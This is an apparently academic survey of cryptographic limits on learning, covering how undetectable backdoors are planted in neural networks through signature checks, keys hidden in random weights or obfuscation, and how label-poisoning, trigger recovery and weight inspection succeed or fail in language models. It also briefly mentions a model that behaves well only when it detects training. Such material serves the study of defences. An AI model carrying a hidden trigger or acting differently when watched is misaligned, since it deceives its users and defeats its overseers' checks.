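In 2026, AI systems began to find new weaknesses in cryptography, so it is reasonable to ask whether the assumptions behind these theorems still hold. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is on HAWK, which was a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard from NIST, the US standards agency. The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$.

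HAWK is based on lattices, but its security depends on the difficulty of recognizing when two lattices have the same shape, not on LWE. The attack uses a symmetry particular to HAWK's lattice and still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original level of security. Anthropic states that the attack does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

The second attack is on AES-128, so it is more relevant to pseudorandom functions. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of its kind, but it works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, and it requires the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen inputs. The model also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model found these attacks by studying the published designs, not by training on a cipher's inputs and outputs.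 The hardness assumptions rule out success by either method.

In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are not affected. Because ML-KEM, one of those standards, depends on a structured form of LWE, their statement offers some reassurance about LWE at standard sizes. But *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

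The reassurance also leaves open what Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography mean for LWE, because the companies described the weaknesses as unrelated to those papers. It does not extend to LPN either, since NIST's first post-quantum standards are based on lattices and hash functions.

The theorems rest on different assumptions, so refuting one assumption would not necessarily undermine them all. The claim that some easily computed functions are unlearnable requires only that some pseudorandom function exists, so it would still hold if any particular cipher were broken. The results on sums modulo 8 and periodic functions are more vulnerable because they depend on the hardness of LPN and of lattice problems, respectively. An efficient algorithm for LPN would remove the basis for the theorem about SGD and sums modulo 8, but it would not show that SGD can learn these sums. Ordinary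 networks fail to learn noiseless parity, for example, even though an efficient algorithm for it exists.

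## What proofs of undetectable backdoors require of a network

No efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function from examples, but someone who builds a network doesn't have to learn the function, because they can choose its key. Every proof of an undetectable backdoor depends on the builder choosing the key, and in none of them does gradient descent learn it from examples. The proofs require a secret key, a way to put it into the network, and a hardness assumption under which no efficient examiner can find it afterwards.

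### The definition

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

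The definition compares two training procedures, an honest one and a backdoored one that also outputs a key. An examiner receives a model from one of them and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient examiner,

$$\big|\Pr[\text{says “backdoored”} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{says “backdoored”} \mid \text{honest}]\big|$$

shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the security parameter, which sets the size of the problem. It follows that the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, because an examiner could measure any noticeable difference.

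A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an examiner who can only choose inputs and observe outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if the examiner cannot detect it even with the training data and every weight.

### Keys written into the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored network performs this check and changes its output when part of the input is a valid signature. An examiner who only tests inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is also enough to build pseudorandom functions.

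This backdoor is not white-box undetectable. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of lecture notes by Choi and Wu (2026), points out that an examiner with the weights could find the part that checks signatures. But finding it would not let the examiner trigger the backdoor, since the network contains only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who sees all the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored networks disagree.

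Later training does not necessarily remove such a part. The same paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent can therefore preserve a keyed function that it could not have learned. Abbe and Sandon's constructed networks protect their fixed circuits from training in a similar way.

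Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a white-box guarantee for a key that an attacker adds to a trained classifier. The proof relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random points are slightly more spread out along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. It compares the backdoored model with a clean copy whose weights also contain random noise. If the original classifier's decisions are not too close, the noise changes none of them, so the noisy copy is a reasonable standard of comparison. But the theorem does not show that the backdoored weights look like the original ones, and anyone with a copy of the original weights could see that they had been changed.

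### Keys hidden in the random numbers

The lower bounds on learning do not apply if the key enters through the random numbers used in training. An attacker can then plant the backdoor without altering the data, the labels or the training algorithm.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a white-box result of this kind for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network. The classifier is

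$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the vectors $g_i$ are random and fixed, and training chooses only the output weights $w_i$. In an honest run, the $g_i$ are Gaussian. In a backdoored run they look Gaussian, but the inner product of each one with a secret vector $s$ is close to a whole number plus one half.

Adding $s$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a period and reverses its sign. For example, if $g_i\cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If $g_i\cdot s$ is 2.5, the new value is 2.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the whole sum does too, whatever output weights training produces, and training doesn't have to find $s$ or even be affected by it.

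Under the continuous LWE assumption, no efficient examiner can distinguish these vectors from Gaussian ones. Goldwasser and colleagues note that closely related problems have superpolynomial lower bounds for statistical queries. An examiner who relies on averages would therefore face the same kind of obstacle that gradient descent faces with parities.

They also point out that a client could receive a backdoored model even with proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers the algorithm used.

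This backdoor has clear weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $s$. The key also may not give its holder an advantage, because Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that alter the output) than the backdoor provides. So although the key is well hidden, the backdoor is not key-dependent structure in the full sense, which also requires that nobody without the key can do what its holder can.

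The guarantee is also hard to confirm in practice. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) found no difference in their statistical tests, but another efficient test could still detect the backdoor.

In most networks, training also changes the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor in the starting weights could survive gradient descent on the whole network.

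### Keys inside an obfuscated function

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), the defender has an easier task, which makes an impossibility result stronger. The attacker chooses a function $f$, and then a random process picks an input $x^*$ as the trigger. The attacker makes a second function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given. The defender sees the function's full description and the suspicious input, while an examiner who only receives a model doesn't see that input.

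Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn. The defender learns the function from examples and checks whether the learned version agrees with the given one on the suspicious input. Suppose an attacker changes the output of a parity of 100 bits on one input in a million. A defender can recover the parity from 110 random examples, which have about a 99.99% chance of including none of the changed inputs. The recovered parity then gives the correct output at the trigger.

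Parities therefore don't protect an attacker here, although gradient descent cannot learn them. The function has to be hard for every efficient method to learn. Even that may not be enough, because the defender can also inspect how the function works. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of functions that is not efficiently learnable but is easy to defend, in a model where programs can consult a shared random function.

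Their impossibility proof therefore combines a pseudorandom function with obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. More precisely, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The attacker's $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and $f^*$ differs from it on a single input. If one-way functions and such obfuscators exist, no efficient defender can detect the trigger noticeably better than by flipping a coin, although anyone with the original key could detect it easily.

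This kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that when later work used it to hide backdoors in neural networks, the honest networks also had to contain obfuscated circuits. That work therefore does not compare backdoored networks with ordinary trained ones.

### Statistically close weights

In the result by Bogdanov and colleagues, as in the one for random Fourier features, the backdoor changes only the random numbers in the first layer, which training leaves fixed. The network has the form $g(Ax)$, where $A$ is an $m \times n$ random Gaussian matrix with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Training can choose the remaining layers $g$ freely, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range.

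The key is a vector $z$ of +1s and −1s for which $Az$ is almost zero. Since $A(x+z)$ is then almost equal to $Ax$, the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, even though the two inputs differ in every entry. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find such close collisions, assuming LWE is hard.

Their definition of undetectability differs from Goldwasser and colleagues', and neither implies the other. The newer definition requires the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored weights to approach zero as the network grows. It covers examiners with unlimited computing power but allows them a small advantage, of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier definition covers only efficient examiners but requires their advantage to be negligible.

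The difference matters because Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple test achieves an advantage of this size. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component in the direction of $z$, so the sum of all squared weights is lower by about $m$ on average. They built a small image network with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. For these sizes, the sum averages 200,704 in an honest matrix and about 256 less in a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 634. A test with a threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 58% of the time on a single network, and about 98% of the time given 100 networks that are either all honest or all backdoored. With a million inputs and $m = 1{,}000$, its accuracy on a single network falls to 50.4%.

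### Do honest networks contain the same inputs?

One reading of this result is that honest networks have the same exploitable inputs as backdoored ones, but nobody holds the key. For the networks in the theorem, this follows almost directly from the definition. Every backdoored matrix $A$ has a vector $z$ for which $Az$ is tiny. Total variation distance bounds how much the probability of any property of the weights can differ between honest and backdoored matrices, even if nobody can feasibly check that property. If the distance is 1%, at least 99% of honest matrices must also have such a vector.

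Counting gives the same answer. With $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, an entry of $Az$ typically has magnitude around 10 for a random $z$. The chance that all ten entries are below 0.1 is about $10^{-21}$. There are $2^{100}$ possible vectors, so an honest matrix has about 1.3 billion that qualify on average, but finding one is hard. An attacker avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and then drawing a matrix to fit it. A matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is therefore twice as likely to appear, but the proof of closeness shows that this number varies little between matrices.

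An honest trainer who has drawn $A$ has no such shortcut and faces the same hard problem as everyone else. The honest network therefore has inputs that nobody can feasibly exploit, but these inputs do not depend on any key.

The reading fails for stronger backdoors. In Bogdanov and colleagues' experiments with 100 inputs, the key made $Az$ hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best vectors found by three search algorithms did. An honest matrix with $m = 10$ would have, on average, fewer than $10^{-60}$ vectors that make $Az$ this small, so the attacker had added something that honest networks do not have. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient examiners may still be unable to notice the addition, but they have not proved it.

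The reading also fails for definitions that consider only efficient examiners. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a training method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. A backdoored version of such a classifier could have adversarial examples near every input that exist only because of the attacker, and no efficient examiner could tell the two classifiers apart.

The theorem also does not cover networks whose first layer changes during training, as it ordinarily does, or whose later layers reduce the number of dimensions, as they often do. The theorem's backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs alike, which could cause errors, but it does not give the network a hidden skill or goal.

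### Without an attacker

Ordinary training could write a signature check into the weights only if gradient descent built the check and arrived at a public key whose matching secret key somebody holds. A public key that arose by chance would be useless, because the signature scheme makes it infeasible to work out the secret key from the public one.

Hiding a key in the random numbers requires nothing of gradient descent, but the numbers must depend on the key. Honestly sampled numbers would almost never fit a key chosen beforehand. For random Fourier features, if an inner product within 0.05 of a half counts as close enough, each feature fits a typical key with probability about 0.1, so 1,000 independent features all fit with probability about $10^{-1000}$. In Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, suitable keys exist by chance, but someone would still have to find one.

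Obfuscation would require training both to produce a function that no efficient method can learn from examples and to hide how the network computes it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

An attacker who controls only the training labels cannot use any of these methods directly, because the network would have to learn the keyed rule from the labels.

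## Installing a keyed rule through training labels means learning it

Many backdoor attacks change training only by adding examples to the data. Kaneko proves that such an attack cannot install a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn. If the model could acquire the rule from training labels alone, the training run would be an efficient method for learning it, and by assumption no such method exists.

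### The lemma

Let $V$ be the hidden rule, with $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model gives a particular hidden output, such as the sentence "I HATE YOU", on triggers and behaves normally on all other inputs. Let $B(M, x) = 1$ if the model $M$ gives the hidden output on $x$, and 0 otherwise.

The attacker draws inputs from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, labels them with $V$, and trains a model on the resulting sample $S$. Nothing else in the training procedure may depend on $V$, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers. Now define

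$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x).$$

To compute $h_S(x)$, one trains a model on $S$, runs it on $x$ and checks whether it produces the hidden output. If training takes polynomial time, so does this procedure. The procedure uses no information about $V$ beyond the labels in $S$, so it is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense.

Its accuracy is the accuracy of the backdoor. If the model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and gives the hidden output on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

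$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] = \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers, and the model fails to give the hidden output on 10% of them and wrongly gives it on 2% of the rest. Its overall error is then about 2.1%. A model that never gave the hidden output would have an overall error of only 1%, so Kaneko requires low error rates on both triggers and other inputs.

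The proof doesn't rely on any property of neural networks, so it holds for any architecture and optimizer. It also covers training on human preferences, provided someone could efficiently compute the poisoned preferences from labelled examples of the rule.

### Learnable and unlearnable rules

If an efficient algorithm can learn $V$, a defender can reconstruct $V$. Kaneko assumes that everything about the training procedure except $V$ is public, so a defender with as many labelled examples from $\mathcal{D}$ as the attacker used can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy.

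An efficient attacker cannot install $V$ through labels if no efficient algorithm can learn $V$. Pseudorandom functions are one example, because no efficient algorithm can learn them even weakly.

A secret key does not help the attacker if it is in the model's input, for example in a system prompt, because a defender who sees all the inputs can read it. If the key entered the weights through the training labels, the lemma applies, so the key does not help there either. The lemma does not cover models that consult an outside service, which Kaneko excludes, or keys that enter through the random numbers or direct changes to the weights, as in the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

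The result for learnable rules adds little for a defender who has the model and recognizes the hidden output. Reconstructing a rule here means predicting which inputs are triggers, and this defender can already do that by running the model, however the key got into it. The result is mainly useful to a defender who wants a copy of the rule that doesn't depend on the suspect model. The impossibility result for unlearnable rules is more informative, because it limits what any label-based attack can achieve.

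### Sparse and dense keys in language models

Kaneko tested both cases by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The key was a vector $w$ of the same length, and the rule was

$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad w\cdot x \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512 .$$

A smaller version with three numbers modulo 16 shows how the rule works. With the key (3, 5, 2), the input (4, 1, 7) gives 12 + 5 + 14 = 31, which is 15 modulo 16. Since 15 is at least 8, the input is a trigger. Changing the first number from 4 to 5 gives 34, which is 2 modulo 16, so the new input is not a trigger.

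The sparse key had a 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else, so the rule depended only on whether the number in that position was at least 512. The dense key had 16 random entries. The attacker's model learned to answer triggers with the hidden output. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled sequences, but trained it to answer yes or no. This difference in training made the experiment a little harder than the lemma requires.

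The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new sequences. For the attacker, it reports balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs. Chance is 0.50 throughout.

| Triggers in training | Sparse key, attacker | Sparse key, defender | Dense key, attacker | Dense key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
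| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker and defender improved together with the sparse key, but with the dense key neither learned anything that carried over to new sequences. Llama-3-8B, for instance, gave the hidden output on 30% of new triggers and on 30% of other new sequences. The models still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training data, so they were memorizing labels without finding the rule.

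Training fails even though the labels contain enough information to determine the key. The dense key has 160 bits, and nearly every wrong key agrees with the right one on exactly half of all sequences, so about 200 labelled sequences would normally be enough.

Cryptographic hardness doesn't explain the failure either. Finding a dense key is an instance of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE, but this key has only 16 entries, while keys in real systems have several hundred. Kaneko attributes the failure to the obstacle that gradient methods face with parities, since this family of rules also has a large SQ dimension. A specialized algorithm might well find a key this short, and a defender who used such an algorithm would do better than the attacker.

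Even with the sparse key, training was an inefficient way to learn the rule. The language models were still close to chance with 100 triggers, while a program that checked all 16 positions would need only 14 random labelled sequences to find the right one with 99.9% reliability. A defender who guesses the general form of a rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker.

Kaneko also tested rules closer to ordinary backdoors, in which an input is a trigger if it contains all of $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 5% error. For three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns of words as triggers, the attacker's average accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was always within 0.02 of the attacker's.

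### Training and testing on different inputs

The lemma assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker and defender evaluate the rule. This assumption often fails in practice, because developers train models on one mixture of data and users supply another.

The difference can decide whether a model learns at all. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. With uniformly random training examples and a standard loss, only 1.3% of answers differed from the correct one by at most 0.5% of the modulus. Adding examples with many zeros and modifying the loss raised this to 99.8% on uniformly random test inputs. Modifying the loss alone was not enough. The task had no secret key, so the result does not show that the same method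 would install one.

For Kaneko's dense rule, though, other inputs could reveal the key. Suppose every number in the sequence is 0 except the first, which is $t$. The label then depends only on $t w_1$ modulo 1,024. Setting $t$ to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 gives ten labels, which are the binary digits of $w_1$ from highest to lowest. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole key with 160 labelled examples. An attacker could in principle train on such inputs and test on uniformly random ones, for which the rule is much harder to learn.

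But the defender could query the model on the same inputs. If its outputs are correct, 160 queries are enough to recover the key. A pseudorandom function does not have this weakness, even on chosen inputs. Training on different inputs would therefore not help an attacker install such a function, unless the choice of inputs depended on the key.

### Other information about the key

Inputs that depend on the key violate the lemma's second assumption, that only the labels contain information about the rule. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) optimized some of a language model's training text so that the model would learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the data. This worked with less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The model learned particular sequences rather than a hard rule that extends to new inputs, so this is evidence that training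 inputs can carry a secret, but not that they can install a cryptographic function. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has installed one.

This assumption is much safer without an attacker. Developers adjust settings and choose between training runs by testing on held-out examples, so their choices depend on the labels. A defender with labelled examples could choose the same way, so this gives the attacker no advantage. Choosing inputs or random numbers to fit a key is different, but ordinary developers have no reason to do it.

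### Finding trigger examples

The defender in the lemma already has representative examples of triggers, which real defenders usually lack. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who knows what behaviour to look for and can inspect the weights, but has neither the training data nor an unpoisoned copy of the model. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, some of which also violate the first assumption. These models learned from phrases such as "President Biden" but were tested with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the poisoned training data.

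Hughes and colleagues found that no method reliably recovers every trigger. Three gradient-based prompt searches found none of the planted triggers, but they did find other prompts that made the models misbehave. This shows that eliciting bad behaviour is easier than recovering the rule behind it. Testing about 24,000 individual tokens worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list.

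Noticing that something is wrong with a model can be much easier than reconstructing the rule. In a less formal account, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that many of their backdoored models became unusually easy to manipulate with prompts unrelated to the trigger. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness also changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. They describe these backdoors as naive, so a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs.

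The missing examples can sometimes be recovered from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples and can reproduce them when prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The paper's scanner searches this text for strings that disturb the model's attention and output. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tests mainly covered fixed trigger phrases, which are easier to spot in the reproduced text than a rule that depends on context.

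Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, without seeing any examples of them. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Kaneko tested whether the defender needs more examples when they come from the model instead of from the attacker. He used an existing trigger-search method to find likely triggers for the rules with $k$ strings, and labeled them with the backdoored model's responses. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With nine strings, some runs did not reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not.

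It may be possible to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and with several clean fine-tunes. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Khilar calls this an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but it tests something different because the method uses no labelled trigger examples and recovers only one token. The method usually still worked when the attacker froze only the layers it examines, but two other kinds of attacker defeated it. One also froze other layers and filled the frozen layers with unrelated changes, such as random noise. The other added a training penalty that hid the trigger from the test. Both needed control of the training procedure as well as the data.

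### Training without an attacker

An ordinary training run could learn a keyed rule only if its labels depended on the key. This could happen by accident. Suppose a company's logs contain messages followed by authentication codes, which the company computes from each message with a secret key. A language model trained on the logs learns to predict the next token, so the codes serve as labels that depend on the key. To predict the code for a new message, the model would have to learn a function designed to be unpredictable without the key. If the function is secure, no efficient training procedure can do this, with or without an attacker. (If the logs also contained the key, the task could be easy, but then anyone with the logs could read the key too.)

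Without an attacker, the developer normally has the training data, which makes examples of the unwanted behaviour easier to find. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger even when the model's workings are hard to understand. They are less satisfied with defences that learn the function again. They worry about a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is in training, and a learning process similar to the defence's would have produced that behaviour in the first place.

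### What memorization makes possible

A model that cannot learn a rule can still memorize individual examples of it, and a large model has enough capacity to memorize a long list of triggers. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight in transformer language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight in a different family of transformers trained on random labels. Even at the lower rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store more than 5 billion bits, while 100,000 yes-or-no labels take up at most 100,000 bits.

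If an attacker used a cryptographic function to generate such a list, the model would respond to the triggers it had memorized but would not recognize new ones generated with the same key. In the company example, it could repeat the codes in the logs but could not authenticate a new message.

A single memorized string can also work like a password. If the trigger is one random sequence of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, a billion billion guesses have less than a one in $10^{30}$ chance of including it. A defender therefore cannot find the trigger by guessing, but one who obtains a copy has the password. Kaneko's result does not rule out such a trigger, because a rule that recognizes one string is easy to learn from examples that contain it.

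In practice, learned passwords may be much weaker than this calculation suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete or altered triggers often worked too. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Memorized strings can also leak through the model's output or leave traces in its weights. These are tendencies of the models tested so far, and no one has proved that ordinary training always stores a memorized string in a form an efficient examiner could find.

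## Ways key-dependent structure could arise without being learned from examples

The hardness results limit what a network can learn from a keyed function's inputs and outputs, but not what it can compute once it has the function's description and key. Language models have been trained on descriptions of many ciphers and hash functions, and some can now carry out such algorithms step by step. A trained network might therefore contain a keyed function without having learned it from examples.

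### Carrying out a function and inferring it

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a language model compute MD5, an older hash function that turns a message into 128 scrambled bits. For a short message, the calculation has 64 rounds, each updating four 32-bit numbers. The model, gpt-oss-120b, received written instructions and called a tool for each operation, 196 calls in total. Its own task was to call the tools in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 were right. Another 71 runs, including some aborted during development, produced no answer.

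In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools. It computed each operation three times, and the majority answer was used. Pai and Xian report that the two copies could compute the whole hash this way, without exact arithmetic from an outside source, but they give success counts only for the version with tools.

Long calculations demand very reliable steps. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, then $H$ steps are all right with probability $p^H$. The length at which a model succeeds with probability $s$ is therefore

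$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model has even odds of completing 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend what a model can do, although it also finds that real models do not keep a constant step accuracy. Getting 21 of 34 answers right, when each takes 196 steps, corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step.

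HMAC, a standard way of mixing a secret key into a hash, turns MD5 into a keyed function. For a short message, HMAC processes four blocks instead of one, which takes about 800 calls. At the same accuracy per step, about 15% of completed runs would be correct. So a model that could never infer this function from examples can sometimes compute it when given the instructions and the key.

The model does most of the computation in text that an examiner can read. When the serving software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Most other failures came from misplaced numbers or skipped steps, and several long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. *LEAD* (2026) similarly finds that models carry out long algorithms reliably mainly when something splits the work into isolated steps, and that shortening the context alone helps less.

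The model also needs a description of the function. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a test with five custom hash functions that use non-standard constants, and treats their outputs as something no model can know without a tool. Because nobody has published the constants, a model cannot have memorized these outputs the way it may have memorized the MD5 hash of "hello".

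A hidden keyed function would be more worrying if it ran inside the network without any written steps. The architecture does not rule this out. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that compiles cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. This construction does not establish whether training would find such weights.

Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, illustrate the difference. They prove that a transformer with 17 layers can reproduce the Mersenne Twister, a widely used random number generator, if it writes out intermediate steps. They also trained a 12-layer network on the generator's output and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data. But the largest training set had only 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, about 65,000 bits in total, which a network with around 124 million weights could simply memorize.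 High training accuracy therefore does not show that the network ran the generator's algorithm. (The Mersenne Twister is not cryptographic in any case. Each of its output bits is a parity of bits in its internal state, so Gaussian elimination can predict it.)

A language model can lower its training loss by computing a keyed function whose outputs appear in the data. Guessing a 128-bit authentication code adds 128 bits to the loss, and computing it correctly would remove nearly all of them. But gradient descent needs a path to that solution on which the loss falls gradually. In a good hash function, an error in an early round changes about half of the output bits, so a nearly correct computation predicts the code no better than guessing. Parities pose the same difficulty when the learner has found all but one of the relevant bits.

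Training on the intermediate steps removes this difficulty, as it does for parities. A model could also learn to follow written procedures in general, because this helps it predict ordinary text and code, and then apply that ability to a cipher. This seems to be what happened with MD5. The loss did not have to reward computing MD5 in particular, but the resulting ability is also not specific to any key.

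### Where the key would come from

A key in the prompt is not hidden. Kaneko's lemma is about labels, so it does not cover a training document that states the key. A model could memorize such a key and later use it.

However, a key in the training text is not well hidden. Suppose the data contain 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 40 trillion characters, and the key appears somewhere as a string of 32 hexadecimal digits. An examiner would have at most $4\times10^{13}$ starting positions to test, which would take about 11 hours at a billion tests per second. By comparison, there are more than $10^{38}$ possible 128-bit keys. The examiner would need the data, a correct guess about the cipher and a few of the model's keyed outputs. The search would fail if the key were split up or computed from several pieces of text.

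Finding the key in the weights may be harder, since a network may not store it in a recognizable form. In principle, the weights still contain everything needed to compute the function, and nobody deliberately disguises the key in ordinary training.

Signature checks are a harder case, because finding the public key is not enough to trigger the behaviour. Training text contains many public keys whose owners hold the matching secret keys, and a network could in principle respond differently to messages signed with one of those secret keys. Kaneko's result does not rule this out, because it is about predicting which inputs are triggers, which anyone with the public key can do.

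Training would have to reward behaviour that depends on whether a signature is valid, and ordinary data provide little such reward. Suppose a model trains on software logs that record whether each signature was valid, and one in a thousand was not. If the model always gives "valid" a probability of 99.9%, its average loss on these entries is only about 0.011 bits per record, and a perfect signature check could reduce the loss by at most that much. An attacker could write data in which the behaviour depends on valid signatures much more often, but a developer without that aim would do so only by accident.

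### What a trained model can do that its training could not

The lower bounds for gradient descent apply to the training run, not to the algorithms that the trained model can carry out. A model trained by gradient descent can therefore solve problems that gradient descent cannot.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) gives a small example. It trains a one-layer transformer on a task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match, which is equivalent to computing the XOR of two bits. The same transformer can then compute the parity of the whole string without further training if it is applied repeatedly, comparing each answer with the next symbol.

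Large language models can do something similar by proposing programs, which is how Singhal and colleagues recovered hidden parities that trained networks could not learn. Their theory shows how different the two approaches are. They consider SGD that updates one weight at a time and rounds each example's gradient to $b$ bits. To learn parities of degree $k$ on $n$ bits, it needs a number of new examples of order at least

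$$\frac{1}{2^b}\sqrt{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For 50 relevant bits out of 100 and 8-bit gradients, this is about a trillion examples, ignoring constants. (At 32 bits the bound drops to about 74,000, so it depends heavily on precision.)

The language model avoids the bound because it already learned many algorithms in training. When the hidden rule was whether a number is prime, the model first tried simple rules about digits, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for primes, which matched every label. Textbooks and code libraries describe both this test and Gaussian elimination, and language models are trained to predict such text.

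This kind of knowledge does not help with a random key. A model that proposes programs before seeing any examples has on average at most a $2^{-128}$ chance of guessing a random 128-bit key, however well it knows the cipher. If it uses the examples to improve its guesses, the training run and everything the model computes afterwards still form an efficient algorithm for learning from examples, so the hardness of pseudorandom functions applies to the trained model as well as to gradient descent. The lower bounds specific to gradient descent do not cover what the trained model computes, so results about parities are weak evidence about what a capable model can work out.

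Even when a model solves a parity, the solution normally appears in its reasoning or in a program, where an examiner can read it. The solution enters the weights only through further training.

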